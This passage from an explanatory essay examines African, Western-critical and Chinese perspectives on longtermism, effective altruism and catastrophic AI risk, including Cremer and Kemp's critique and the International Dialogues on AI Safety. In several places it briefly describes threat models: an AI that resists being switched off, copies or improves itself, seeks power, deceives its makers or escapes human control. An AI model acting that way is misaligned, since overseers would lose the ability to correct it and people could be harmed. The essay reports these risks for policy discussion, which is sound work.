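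Shakir Mohamed, a South African researcher at the London laboratory DeepMind, made a related case the same year with Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac. They drew attention to the poorly paid people who label training data, and to companies that test systems on populations with weak legal protection. One example was Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on elections in Kenya and Nigeria. The three researchers still saw value in thinking about the future, and wanted developers to use decolonial theory as a kind of foresight and to learn from the communities their systems affect.

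Labelling work for ChatGPT is an example of what these thinkers object to. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI's product was made safer for its users with the help of Kenyan workers who took home less than $2 an hour for reading and labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse.

Timnit Gebru, who was born in Ethiopia and runs a research institute in the United States, connects such harms directly to longtermism. In a 2024 paper, she and Torres argued that the ambition to build AGI has roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that companies use talk of safety and of benefiting humanity to avoid accountability.

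The low pay and the dependence on foreign firms are real, but that does not show that warnings about extinction cause or conceal them. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found no sign that such warnings distract people from present harms, though they recruited nobody in Africa. The bargaining power of foreign companies is an obvious alternative explanation for the low wages. Gebru and Torres have a stronger case when, like Grba, they distrust companies that warn about AGI while trying to build it.

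The two concerns also call for partly different remedies. Halting the largest models would not raise data labellers' pay, and a minimum wage for labellers would not stop a dangerous system. Some remedies proposed by African scholars go further than either. According to the University of Cape Town, some authors want to use ubuntu to create a data commons, in which communities would govern data together instead of selling it. A company could also endanger African ethical values without building a superintelligence. *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence* identifies the drive for profit as the main threat because it endangers the value of relationships and of personhood.

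### Is effective altruism neocolonial?

Critics have accused effective altruists of neocolonialism, which is control that continues after formal independence through money, international institutions and cultural influence. The accusation is mainly about effective altruists' health charities in sub-Saharan Africa, which has 16 per cent of the world's population and 67 per cent of the people who live on less than $2.15 a day. The critics say effective altruists keep people poor, make them dependent and do not listen to them.

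The charge about poverty draws on older criticism of aid. Dambisa Moyo, a Zambian economist, argued in *Dead Aid* (2009) that decades of aid had encouraged corruption and weakened African institutions. She mainly criticized money given to governments, so her argument does not apply directly to bednets handed to families. An aid worker who writes as "Carneades" complains that effective-altruist charities take jobs away from communities and do work that their members could learn to do themselves.

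Matthew Doran, an Oxford geography graduate, makes the Marxist version of this objection in *Capitalism, power and epistemology* (2022). He compares effective altruism to food banks, which feed people efficiently without changing the causes of their hunger. He cites an estimate by the anthropologist Jason Hickel and his colleagues that rich countries gained $242 trillion from poorer ones between 1990 and 2015 through unequal prices in trade, some thirty times what they gave in aid. The figure depends on what one assumes fair prices would have been, and many economists would dispute the method. Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that bednets make anyone poorer. Doran accepts that the movement has helped reduce poverty and deaths, and says he will keep using its advice on where to give.

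Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, and MacAskill reply that they recommend charities with measurable benefits and check for harmful side effects because earlier aid failed. The anthropologist China Scherz found in her fieldwork with Ugandan charities that many recipients preferred food, medicine or money to programmes meant to build their capacity, though this may only mean that those programmes were bad. The effective altruists Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead argued that the movement's usual programmes do little for economic growth, and their essay won a prize on the EA Forum. There is no good evidence that these charities keep people poor. It is still unclear whether the same money would do more good if spent on political or economic change.

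The charge about dependence has a clearer mechanism. Emily Clough, a political scientist, argues that when a charity provides good schools or clinics in one district, the government has less reason to maintain its own services and may cut them, so people the charity doesn't reach lose services they had a right to. The American philosopher Larry Temkin adds that charities can hire skilled staff away from the public sector. The economists Angus Deaton and Daron Acemoglu, who both work in the United States, worry that citizens will stop expecting essential services from their governments, and that governments will stop trying to provide them.

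Karnofsky answers that help has indirect benefits. A child who survives malaria can go to school, and a family with some money can start a business, so people become more able to make political demands. The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings thinks effective altruists have mostly avoided a conflict between effectiveness and democracy so far because they began with simple health measures. She expects this conflict to grow with their influence. Researchers could test Clough's mechanism by comparing public spending in similar districts with and without such charities. The mechanism seems more likely to operate where a charity runs a whole service than where it hands out mosquito nets.

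The third charge is the hardest to answer. Anthony Kalulu, a Ugandan farmer and activist, says that even the Gates Foundation occasionally supports small grassroots projects, but effective altruists do not. Monique Deveaux, a philosopher in Canada, argues that outside aid can draw resources away from local organising. Doran goes further, arguing that effective altruists cannot take some objections into account because they accept only evidence they can quantify. Taillandier and colleagues found a milder form of the problem. Specialists had defined certain tropical diseases as "neglected" in contrast to malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, but an effective altruist with no background in the subject grouped them all together when calculating where a donation would do most good. Some interviewees themselves wondered how far an intelligent outsider could get by reading.

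Defenders point to charities that give poor families cash and let them decide how to spend it. GiveWell has also paid for surveys in Ghana and Kenya that asked people how they would weigh saving a life against raising incomes. These concessions are real but limited, because a family that receives cash chooses what to buy but has no say in how much of the movement's money goes to families and how much to AI safety.

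Only that last part of the neocolonial charge also applies to work on AI. AI safety researchers do not run clinics that could displace a government's, and critics do not accuse them of keeping Africans poor. But if a small number of people in California and London decide how much risk everyone should bear, people elsewhere have good reason to object. This objection supports giving poorer countries a vote on AI policy, and people can make it without thinking the risk is small.

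The complaints about charity also conflict with a common complaint about longtermism. Some critics want effective altruists to return their attention from the far future to present poverty, while others see their work on present poverty as a form of control. Moving money from AI safety to bednets would not satisfy both groups.

### Disagreement among African writers

Some Africans adopt the longtermist premise that the decolonial critics reject. A Kenyan contributor to the EA Forum, responding to the essays edited by Greaves and colleagues, describes longtermism as a moral stance that weighs future generations as heavily as our own comfort. The writer notes that Kenya's median age is barely twenty, so today's decisions on education and energy will matter for a very long time, and adds that each tree felled in the Congo Basin means less rain a century from now.

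The same writer considers Carlsmith's essay on power-seeking AI, from the collection edited by Greaves and colleagues, already relevant to Africa because algorithms set crop prices and manage water there. The comparison is loose, because Carlsmith worries about systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes, while a pricing algorithm can do great harm by doing exactly what its owner wants. Birhane would recognise the pricing algorithm as her subject and want to know who owns it.

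Mubarak and Ajayi's exchange in Nigeria showed a similar division. Nyamudo shares Mubarak's concern for the unborn but does not use his theory. Other African researchers work directly on catastrophic risks from AI.

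## Researchers who accept the risk and reject the philosophy

Several researchers who work on catastrophic risk, in Africa and elsewhere, want governments to act on the dangers of AI but don't accept the usual longtermist argument for doing so. Some of them know that argument well, because they have worked at institutes that effective altruists helped to fund.

### Cremer and Kemp on the techno-utopian approach

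Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, criticised the study of existential risk from the inside. Carla Zoe Cremer belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed in Oxford, and Luke Kemp to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In a revised version, *Democratising Risk* (2024), they call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach", a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Its argument has three steps:

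1. A future with the most advanced technology possible could contain an enormous amount of well-being, especially if posthuman beings live happier lives than ours.
2. Losing that future, or never reaching it, would be an existential catastrophe.
3. People today therefore have an overwhelming duty to prevent such a catastrophe, by exceptional measures if necessary.

Few writers accept all of this without qualification, but Cremer and Kemp think the best-known books share its vision, including Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. They doubt that most people share it. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90 per cent were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they object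 to letting a small, well-funded minority decide which risks everyone else should run.

Ord tries to avoid imposing his values by leaving open what humanity's potential is. He wants people to reduce existential risk to a minimum and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient worldwide discussion of which future to aim for. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can tell whether our potential is safe before deciding what it is. A transhumanist would see a permanent halt to AI as a disaster, while someone content with human life as it is might see it as a rescue. Ord could reply that almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, which Cremer and Kemp grant. That reply covers AI systems that might kill everyone, but it doesn't help people choose between building superintelligence slowly and never building it.

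Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of what causes global catastrophes and what could cause extinction from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society, to keep these disputes out of the science. A virologist could then estimate the danger of a pathogen without taking a view on space settlement. Cremer and Kemp note that journalists have often reported Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, although it also covers disasters that people would survive.

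### Their doubts about ranking AI first

Cremer and Kemp are less sure than Ord that AI is the greatest danger. They question the value of the survey of machine-learning researchers on which his estimate relies. They suspect that AI ranks above climate change partly because there is so little evidence to limit what a writer can imagine. A writer can describe in full how a machine kills everybody, whereas decades of climate data rule out many accounts of extinction by climate change. Cremer and Kemp warn that a field "will end up writing science fiction" if it searches for a single cause of extinction.

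These researchers prefer the methods used in climate science and disaster planning to study how a hazard interacts with a society's weaknesses and its attempts to protect itself. For example, a government might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a nuclear war then destroyed the equipment, the warming that the particles had masked would arrive quickly. Studied alone, the spraying doesn't appear to pose a direct risk of global catastrophe, but such an interruption would probably be catastrophic.

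Although they doubt AI's rank among the risks, they call developing advanced AI "a particularly existentially risky course of action" and criticise Ord for recommending research on safe AGI over delaying or stopping it. Like AlgorithmWatch, they blame technological determinism, and their counterexample is weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty against such methods seems to have curtailed further research. The example shows that states can give up a military technology, but AI would be harder to stop because it promises companies profits that weather modification never did.

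They also distrust expected value when probabilities are tiny and uncertain. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger who claims to be a wizard offers you 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for your wallet. Even if you think there is only a one in a quadrillion chance he is telling the truth, the offer is worth a thousand happy days in expectation, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. Longtermists usually reply that the chance of an AI catastrophe is nowhere near that small. Cremer and Kemp think this reply merely sidesteps the problem, and does so only if the estimates for AI are trustworthy. It is still a sufficient answer for someone who is deciding only about AI and thinks the danger is 1 per cent or more.

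They worry most that attempts to prevent extinction could cause a disaster. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch its weapons. One study they cite found that more people died in natural disasters when governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size of the disaster. They fear that governments could use Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) to justify similar powers. It considers what states would have to do if someone invented a cheap way to destroy civilisation, and his suggestions include having every citizen wear a tag with cameras and microphones.

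Cremer and Kemp would therefore put proposals to citizens' assemblies and bring people with different values into the field. They cite theoretical work suggesting that a varied group often solves problems better than a uniform group of more able people. They also expect voters to refuse policies that might kill them. Their refusal gives some protection against fanatics, but voters have less reason to refuse a risk that falls mostly on future generations, who can't vote. A citizens' assembly in Ireland also has no authority over a company in California.

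### Replies from effective altruists

Cremer announced the paper in an EA Forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), where she reported that some reviewers had tried to stop its publication. The discussion that followed was as much about the movement's conduct as about the arguments.

The most detailed critic, a commenter called Rubi, thought the paper covered too many topics and asserted more than it argued. Rubi's main example was "differential technological development", the policy of hastening protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp say it is unclear why this would be easier than a ban. An obvious reason is that one country can pay for protective research by itself, while a ban works only if its rivals comply. Rubi also complained that the paper ignored the difficulty of giving future generations a voice in a democracy. Cremer answered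 that the paper was meant to list open questions, like a research agenda, and that no paper could meet every counterargument. Her defence is fair for most of the paper but weaker on democracy, because the paper takes a side there.

Other commenters said that the paper misrepresented Bostrom. He recommends worldwide surveillance only if his hypothesis is true, says he isn't sure that it is, and spends a paragraph on how a despot could abuse such a system. Cremer replied that what matters is how readers with power will understand him, and that Bostrom had published in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. The commenters are right that the paper leaves out an important condition when it says that he argues for the need for surveillance. Cremer's point also holds, because a policymaker who read only the box might miss that condition too.

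Longtermists had similar disputes with Torres. *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* points out that Torres quoted Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk should be the first four priorities, but left out the opening words, which limit it to "standard utilitarians". A friendlier reply, *Response to Torres' The Case Against Longtermism*, accepts many of the objections to Bostrom but argues that they don't apply to Ord, Greaves and MacAskill. Cremer and Kemp think Ord avoids them only nominally, because the last chapter of his book celebrates expansion into space and he counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe.

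Cremer and her co-author reject less of the philosophy than their critics assumed. Asked whether they hated longtermism, Cremer replied that both of them were longtermists, though probably not techno-utopian ones, and that nobody needed to abandon the approach entirely. They wrote partly for academics outside the field whom the techno-utopian framing had so far "repelled". That supports the idea that the philosophy has put some potential recruits off AI safety, but it is an impression, and they don't say how many such academics they had met.

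### A case addressed to the Global South

Cecil Abungu, a doctoral student at Cambridge, coordinates the ILINA Program, which supports African researchers working on AI safety. He and four co-authors, two of them also current or former ILINA researchers, wrote a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, leave China and Singapore out of the Global South and address governments that have wars, poverty and weak institutions to deal with already. Their argument runs as follows:

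1. Companies may build AI that does most economically valuable work as well as people do, perhaps within five to ten years.
2. Businesses, governments and armed groups nearly everywhere will use it, wherever it is made.
3. Many countries in the Global South are unusually vulnerable to its effects.
4. Domestic laws can't keep the harm out, because users can evade a block and the computers involved may be abroad.
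5. These countries should therefore try to influence how companies develop the technology, and should start now.

The argument depends mostly on the vulnerabilities in its third step. Poorer countries have grown by selling cheap labour, so they lose their main advantage if foreign firms replace call centres with software or overseas factories with robots. Armed groups could obtain autonomous weapons from foreign backers, as the warring sides in Sudan have reportedly obtained drones. Constant automated surveillance would be harder to resist where courts are corrupt and officials remember how earlier dictatorships ruled.

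The fourth danger is manipulation. Abungu and colleagues cite surveys in which people in Brazil, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in rich countries do, and add that lower levels of education make false claims harder to detect. But the people who reported this trust may not be the less educated ones, since international surveys in poorer countries often reach mainly educated city-dwellers. The fifth danger is cultural. Companies train their models mostly on Western text and then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. One study found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave far more secular responses than GPT-3, and attributed the change to this adjustment. Abungu and colleagues doubt that retraining a finished model on local data would alter its basic values.

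Longtermists worry most about the sixth danger, a system that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, resists being switched off and eventually kills a great many people, or everyone. Abungu and colleagues give two moral reasons for concern. Mass death in the Global South would be especially unjust if it came from a technology that mainly benefits rich countries. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, which conflicts with the care for descendants in many communities' traditions. They illustrate this care with an anthropologist's 1955 account of southern Africa. They don't estimate how many descendants there might be.

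Mubarak wanted African governments to gain influence over global AI rules because he accepted longtermism. Abungu and colleagues make nearly the same recommendation based on the interests of people alive now, with future generations as an additional reason. A government could therefore adopt the policy without deciding whether longtermism is correct.

The argument is weakest in its fourth and fifth steps. Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI, but in July 2024, some months before their paper appeared, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data. It lifted the order after the company agreed to changes, so domestic action can evidently achieve something, at least in a large market. Abungu and colleagues recommend expert study groups, national policies and coalitions that put pressure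 on AI companies and Western governments, but they don't explain why a company would listen to a coalition of small markets. They also leave out most of the benefits of AI, such as medical advice in places with few doctors, which a government would have to weigh before trying to slow the technology.

### Premises kept and dropped

The table compares both positions with the six premises of the longtermist case.

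| Premise | Cremer and Kemp | Abungu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone's well-being counts equally, including future people's | Future people matter, but equal weight is open to debate | Future people matter, because local traditions care for descendants |
| 2. Add up well-being, weighted by probability | Rejected as a basis for policy on extreme risks | Not used |
| 3. The future could hold vastly more people | Not relied on | Not used |
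| 4. Extinction would forfeit the value of those lives | Left to a separate ethical debate | Extinction is worse because it ends future generations |
| 5. AI is a leading cause of extinction | Advanced AI is dangerous, but its rank is unproven | Extinction is possible, and AI has five other dangers |
| 6. Reducing the risk deserves priority | Citizens should decide | Yes, together with the other five dangers |

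Other researchers change only one part of the case. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, changes the fifth premise. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken economies and political institutions until they collapse irreversibly after a shock that a healthier society would have survived. Her argument neither relies on the first four premises nor refutes them. If she is right, a regulator who deals with manipulation and insecure software is also reducing existential risk, and AlgorithmWatch and the longtermists have much less to disagree about. But almost any harm could contribute to such a collapse, so the hypothesis gives little help in choosing between harms. Accumulated harms also seem more likely to ruin a civilisation than to kill everyone.

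Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, objects to building AI agents that maximise a goal. If designers describe the goal even slightly wrongly, such an agent may do something terrible. He and his collaborators instead design agents that try to reach an acceptable range of outcomes and go no further. He developed this work partly through AI Safety Camp, a research programme with close ties to effective altruists and rationalists. Metz also advised against maximising machines, but because he wanted machines to respect dignity, while Heitzig's concern is safety. Neither this advice nor Heitzig's reason for it settles whether a human donor should maximise.

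Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician in Switzerland, thinks recommendation algorithms are already dangerous because they influence what billions of people watch. He co-founded Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare videos so that their combined judgements can guide recommendations. His priority makes sense if one simply counts the living people a system affects.

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking research group that grew out of effective altruism, has worked on AI regulation in Spain and on how Argentina could feed itself if a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption dimmed the sun. An Argentine minister can want a food plan like this to protect Argentines alive now, so the group has little need to persuade her of longtermism. Some organisers argue that outreach in general doesn't need longtermism.

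### Does the order of AI problems change?

Rejecting longtermism changes the order of priorities only if the chance of extinction is fairly low. Suppose a government could halve one of two risks at the same cost. One is a 5 per cent chance that AI-designed weapons kill a billion people. The other is a 0.1 per cent chance, Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure, that a misaligned system kills all eight billion. Halving the weapons risk saves an expected 25 million living people and halving the misalignment risk saves 4 million, so a government that counts only the living should work on weapons. If it also counts 10¹⁴ future people, it should work on misalignment, because halving that risk saves an expected 50 billion people, 2,000 times as many as halving the weapons risk.

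If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, as Ord estimates, halving it saves an expected 400 million living people, so the government should put misalignment first on either view. For someone who counts only the living, the order changes when the risk is a little over 0.6 per cent. Most of the disagreement between that person and Ord is therefore about the fifth premise. The harms to jobs and cultures that Abungu and colleagues describe count for little in a longtermist calculation unless they last for centuries, but they are a good reason for a Kenyan minister to act.

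The philosophy that Cremer and Kemp blame for reckless development also contains one of the best arguments for waiting. Rejecting its transhumanism weakens the case for building superintelligence, but ignoring future people removes a strong reason to pause AI. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. By contrast, a sick person who cares only about people alive now might accept a considerable risk for the chance of an early cure.

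Researchers can consistently accept the risk from AI and reject the philosophy, as Shulman and Thornley's calculation for present people suggested. This position is harder to defend for someone who also distrusts estimates of the risk's probability. A citizens' assembly with money for either flood defences or AI safety will ask how likely each disaster is. Cremer and Kemp suggest a plausibility test, which would work well for excluding far-fetched dangers like the wizard. It wouldn't tell the assembly how to divide its money between two dangers that both pass.

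### How far money biases the testimony

By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given about $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that work concerned extinction. It had also given more than $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Cremer worked. Cremer wrote that senior scholars had privately warned her and Kemp that criticising central figures could cost them funding from effective altruists. Some of these scholars tried to prevent the paper's publication. It went through 28 versions and more than twenty reviewers, and she said she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it.

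Cremer said she didn't know whether the fears were justified. Funders quickly replied that they weren't. MacAskill apologised for what the two had gone through and offered to help pay for critical work. Another grant-maker wrote that the paper wouldn't count against them or their institutions in his decisions, and a third said that whoever had predicted retaliation did not speak for Open Philanthropy. One of the pair later wrote that their dealings with its staff also suggested the opposite of what they had been warned about. Although there is good evidence that people feared retaliation, there is no evidence that a funder punished anyone.

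Fear of losing jobs or funding can distort what researchers say, even if the fear is unfounded. Cremer said that many effective altruists thanked them in private and wouldn't have dared to write the paper. One commenter stayed anonymous, expecting open disagreement to end any prospect of a job or grant. Funders can also discourage dissent without meaning to, because a grant-maker who thinks a conclusion is wrong will tend to think the research behind it is poor. Published work by people who depend on such grants probably understates their doubts about longtermism, though nobody can say by how much.

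Cremer also observed that the best predictor of how negatively reviewers reacted was how strongly they identified with effective altruism. Her sample was small, and she and Kemp had chosen about half the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. Readers later learned that Torres had originally been a co-author, which the announcement did not mention. Torres had already accused several longtermists of sympathy with white supremacy, so some of the hostility may have been towards Torres and not the criticism.

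Cremer and Kemp had little to gain within their field by attacking its founding ideas, so their rejection of the philosophy is probably sincere. Their belief that studying human extinction matters is less convincing, because their jobs depended on that research. Critics outside the movement also have incentives, because a magazine is more likely to publish an attack on a billionaire's philosophy than a qualified defence of it.

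The same reasoning applies to Abungu and colleagues. CIGI, which published their paper, lists as supporters the governments of Canada and Ontario and its founder, the businessman Jim Balsillie, so the paper did not need an effective-altruist publisher. But Abungu is affiliated with Kemp's centre in Cambridge, and another co-author works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Bostrom's institute, so their views on misalignment are not independent of the movement's. Their warnings about wages, authoritarian rule and culture come largely from other literatures. The views of scientists in China who are paid by state universities are more independent evidence of the danger of extinction.

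## How concern about AI catastrophe spread in China and elsewhere in Asia

Most of the Chinese scientists who warn about AI work at state universities and institutes, so effective altruists do not pay their salaries. But books and meetings from people around the movement helped interest some of them in the subject. In Singapore, the government did most of the organising. There is much less evidence from Japan and India.

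### How Chinese scientists came to the subject

Technical experts in China have worried about catastrophic risks since at least the late 2010s, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews. In 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed institute, published principles that encouraged research on the risks of superintelligence. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, who sat on a committee advising the government on AI, wrote an article with colleagues about the dangers of AGI, taking much of their summary of possible safeguards from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Huang also endorsed the Chinese edition of *Human Compatible*, in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that machines should be uncertain about what people want and let people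 correct them. A Chinese translation of Ord's *The Precipice* existed by August 2022, according to gpcn's EA Forum post *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*.

In May 2023, Chinese academics and business leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One of them, Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the United Nations Security Council the same year that AI might cause human extinction. He said the short-term risk was that nobody had found a way to stop AI exploiting human weaknesses, and the long-term risk was that nobody had given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect people.

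At the opening of China's main AI conference in 2024, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only Chinese winner of computing's Turing Award, compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. He expected great destruction, whether from the machines themselves or from malicious people, but gave no probability or date.

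Yao founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with Russell, the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), published by Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang started there, lists five meetings of the Dialogues.

| Meeting | What the joint statement asks for |
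|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, 2024 | No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers |
| Venice, 2024 | States should prepare together for emergencies and fund independent ways to check safety claims |
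| Shanghai, 2025 | Governments should set red lines, and researchers should work on systems that are safe by design |
| London, 2026 | States should act together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons |

The participants in London predicted that people with very few resources would acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree, in a legal compact, on capability levels that trigger testing and, if necessary, a delayed release. They thought delay was especially important for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. Chinese companies publish many of the best of these models. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who also works at Tsinghua, had argued in February 2025 that open models may be easier to misuse but are safer overall, because outsiders can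 find their faults. Chinese experts who share a fear of catastrophe therefore disagree about one of the main ways to prevent it.

### How much effective altruism contributed

The clearest link to effective altruism is Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that Brian Tse runs. Tse spoke at the movement's main conference about the risks of conflict between great powers, in a talk published in 2019 and listed in the EA Forum's *China* index. Concordia translated English papers on AI alignment and ran a lecture series with speakers from Western laboratories and safety groups. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the first *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led for the British government.

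Western organisations from the same circle also brought people together. Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety before it published the extinction statement. FAR.AI, an American safety nonprofit, lists Zhang on its page about the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* as a signatory in Oxford, Beijing and Venice.

Governments mattered more to what happened next. Britain invited China to its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes. According to Singer and colleagues, a few well-connected Chinese experts then wanted a Chinese counterpart. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in reply to Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association opened in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI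 summit.

Effective altruists helped with translations, lectures and introductions, but they did not contribute to Yao's standing or to the Chinese government's wish to take part in international talks. Yao still did not identify the danger independently, because Chinese and Western signatories have read some of the same books and spent three years drafting statements together.

### The reasons the scientists give

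The extinction statement gives no reason for its demand, but the participants in London end their statement by warning that a catastrophe would kill people, cost a great deal and destroy public trust in AI, as the Chernobyl accident damaged nuclear power even though modern reactors are much safer. In the English version, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. In the official Chinese translation, it is hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Nobody seems to have done a cost-benefit calculation, since a difference that large would have mattered in one.

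Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, led the drafting of a 2024 paper that treats AI safety as a global public good. A public good benefits everyone, including those who don't contribute, so each government has a self-interested reason to cooperate but is also tempted to leave the work to others. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in the magazine Noema, Gardels compares the Venice meeting to the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned about nuclear weapons as "members of the species Man". That appeal treats Chinese and American lives equally, as effective altruists do, but it doesn't depend on counting future people.

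The Chinese association's founding document also calls for fairness between countries. It urges the leaders in AI to help other nations with infrastructure, testing and governance. Mubarak made a similar appeal in Nigeria.

The speakers do not appeal to the number of future people in any of these statements. That is weak evidence about their private views, because a joint statement includes only what every signatory will accept, and Bengio and Russell signed the same texts. But it shows that the signatories could agree on a warning about human survival without relying on longtermism.

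### Loss of control in official texts

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so officials who promote AI *anquan* may be talking about preventing extinction, stopping cyberattacks or censoring content. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to assess the *anquan* of their models, mainly to prevent politically sensitive output. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue with China on catastrophic risks but argues that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

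Some official texts do address human control over AI. The science ministry's 2021 ethical norms call for AI to remain under human control at all times. A national standards committee's safety framework, published in September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from humans. The association's 2025 document proposes early warnings for systems that pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and its Chinese version uses an equally strong phrase. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI, and the official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring and emergency response.

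The scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo at that session. Three months later he warned in Shanghai that humans could lose control if AI repeatedly improved itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. State media mentioned "loss of control" after another leadership study session, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* of February 2026. That month the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed testing body, added risks from the most advanced models to its safety benchmark. By September 2026 the AI regulator had also raised loss of control, according to a headline in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

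How much this concern shapes policy is less clear. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape human control but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely to happen soon. When Singer and colleagues wrote, the Chinese association seemed to have no budget, staff or research teams, while Britain's institute had £50 million a year and over 100 staff. The association's name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably backed the association largely to take part in global discussions, although they think the experts who lead it are sincere.

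Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed voluntary safety commitments. Concordia runs its own tests of leading models and reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

### Obstacles to the movement in China

Chinese leaders have been willing to discuss AI catastrophe, but effective altruists have found it much harder to organise there. Foreign nonprofits must file all their activities with the police, according to the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Domestic groups must get approval from two authorities and accept Party supervision, and officials informally bar broad fields such as advocacy and religion. In *China's Overseas NGO Law and the Future of International Civil Society*, Holbig and Lang found that officials applied the foreign-nonprofit law, which took effect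 in January 2017, differently from place to place. Companies face simpler rules, as Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026) explains.

*Retrospective case study of community building landscape* (2024) describes an eight-week fellowship that an organiser called Arghya founded at New York University's Shanghai campus in September 2022. Its advertisements avoided the vocabulary of effective altruism. The committee that approves student clubs was friendly but worried about foreign influence, because the group had ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. Administrators wanted the group to meet off campus or merge with another club. Arghya eventually paused it indefinitely and advised students against carrying on alone, partly out of fear that listeners would misinterpret them.

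The students themselves had liked the course. Of the last group of twelve, nine attended every meeting, about four pledged a tenth of their income or began a trial of the pledge, and one seriously considered a career in AI safety. They had volunteered for the course at an unusually international university, so little can be inferred from their enthusiasm about other Chinese students. Still, the group ended because of the administration, not because of objections to its ideas.

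Others report hostility to the ideas too. Simon Zhang, a mainland Chinese reader of the EA Forum, thought even a well-informed article there might understate how hostile the Chinese internet is to foreign ideologies. The harshest account is by Lao Mein, a Chinese LessWrong user, who wrote in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (April 2023) that the country's few AI safety enthusiasts were mostly foreigners or people living abroad, who repeated Western ideas in English. A second post, *AI Safety in China*, called effective altruism "a toxic brand" because people distrust altruism itself. Lao Mein's colleagues, however, found AI risk interesting and said they would change jobs to work on it if the pay was good. Lao Mein recommended well-paid technical research with no connection to the movement.

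A commenter suggested a historical reason for the distrust: many Chinese families remember people who claimed moral superiority and deceived them. Yet the state also celebrates self-sacrifice, most famously through the soldier Lei Feng, and another reader knew many young Chinese people who wanted to do good. This reader's interview about AI safety with a Chinese magazine drew more than 100,000 views and, by the reader's account, only positive comments.

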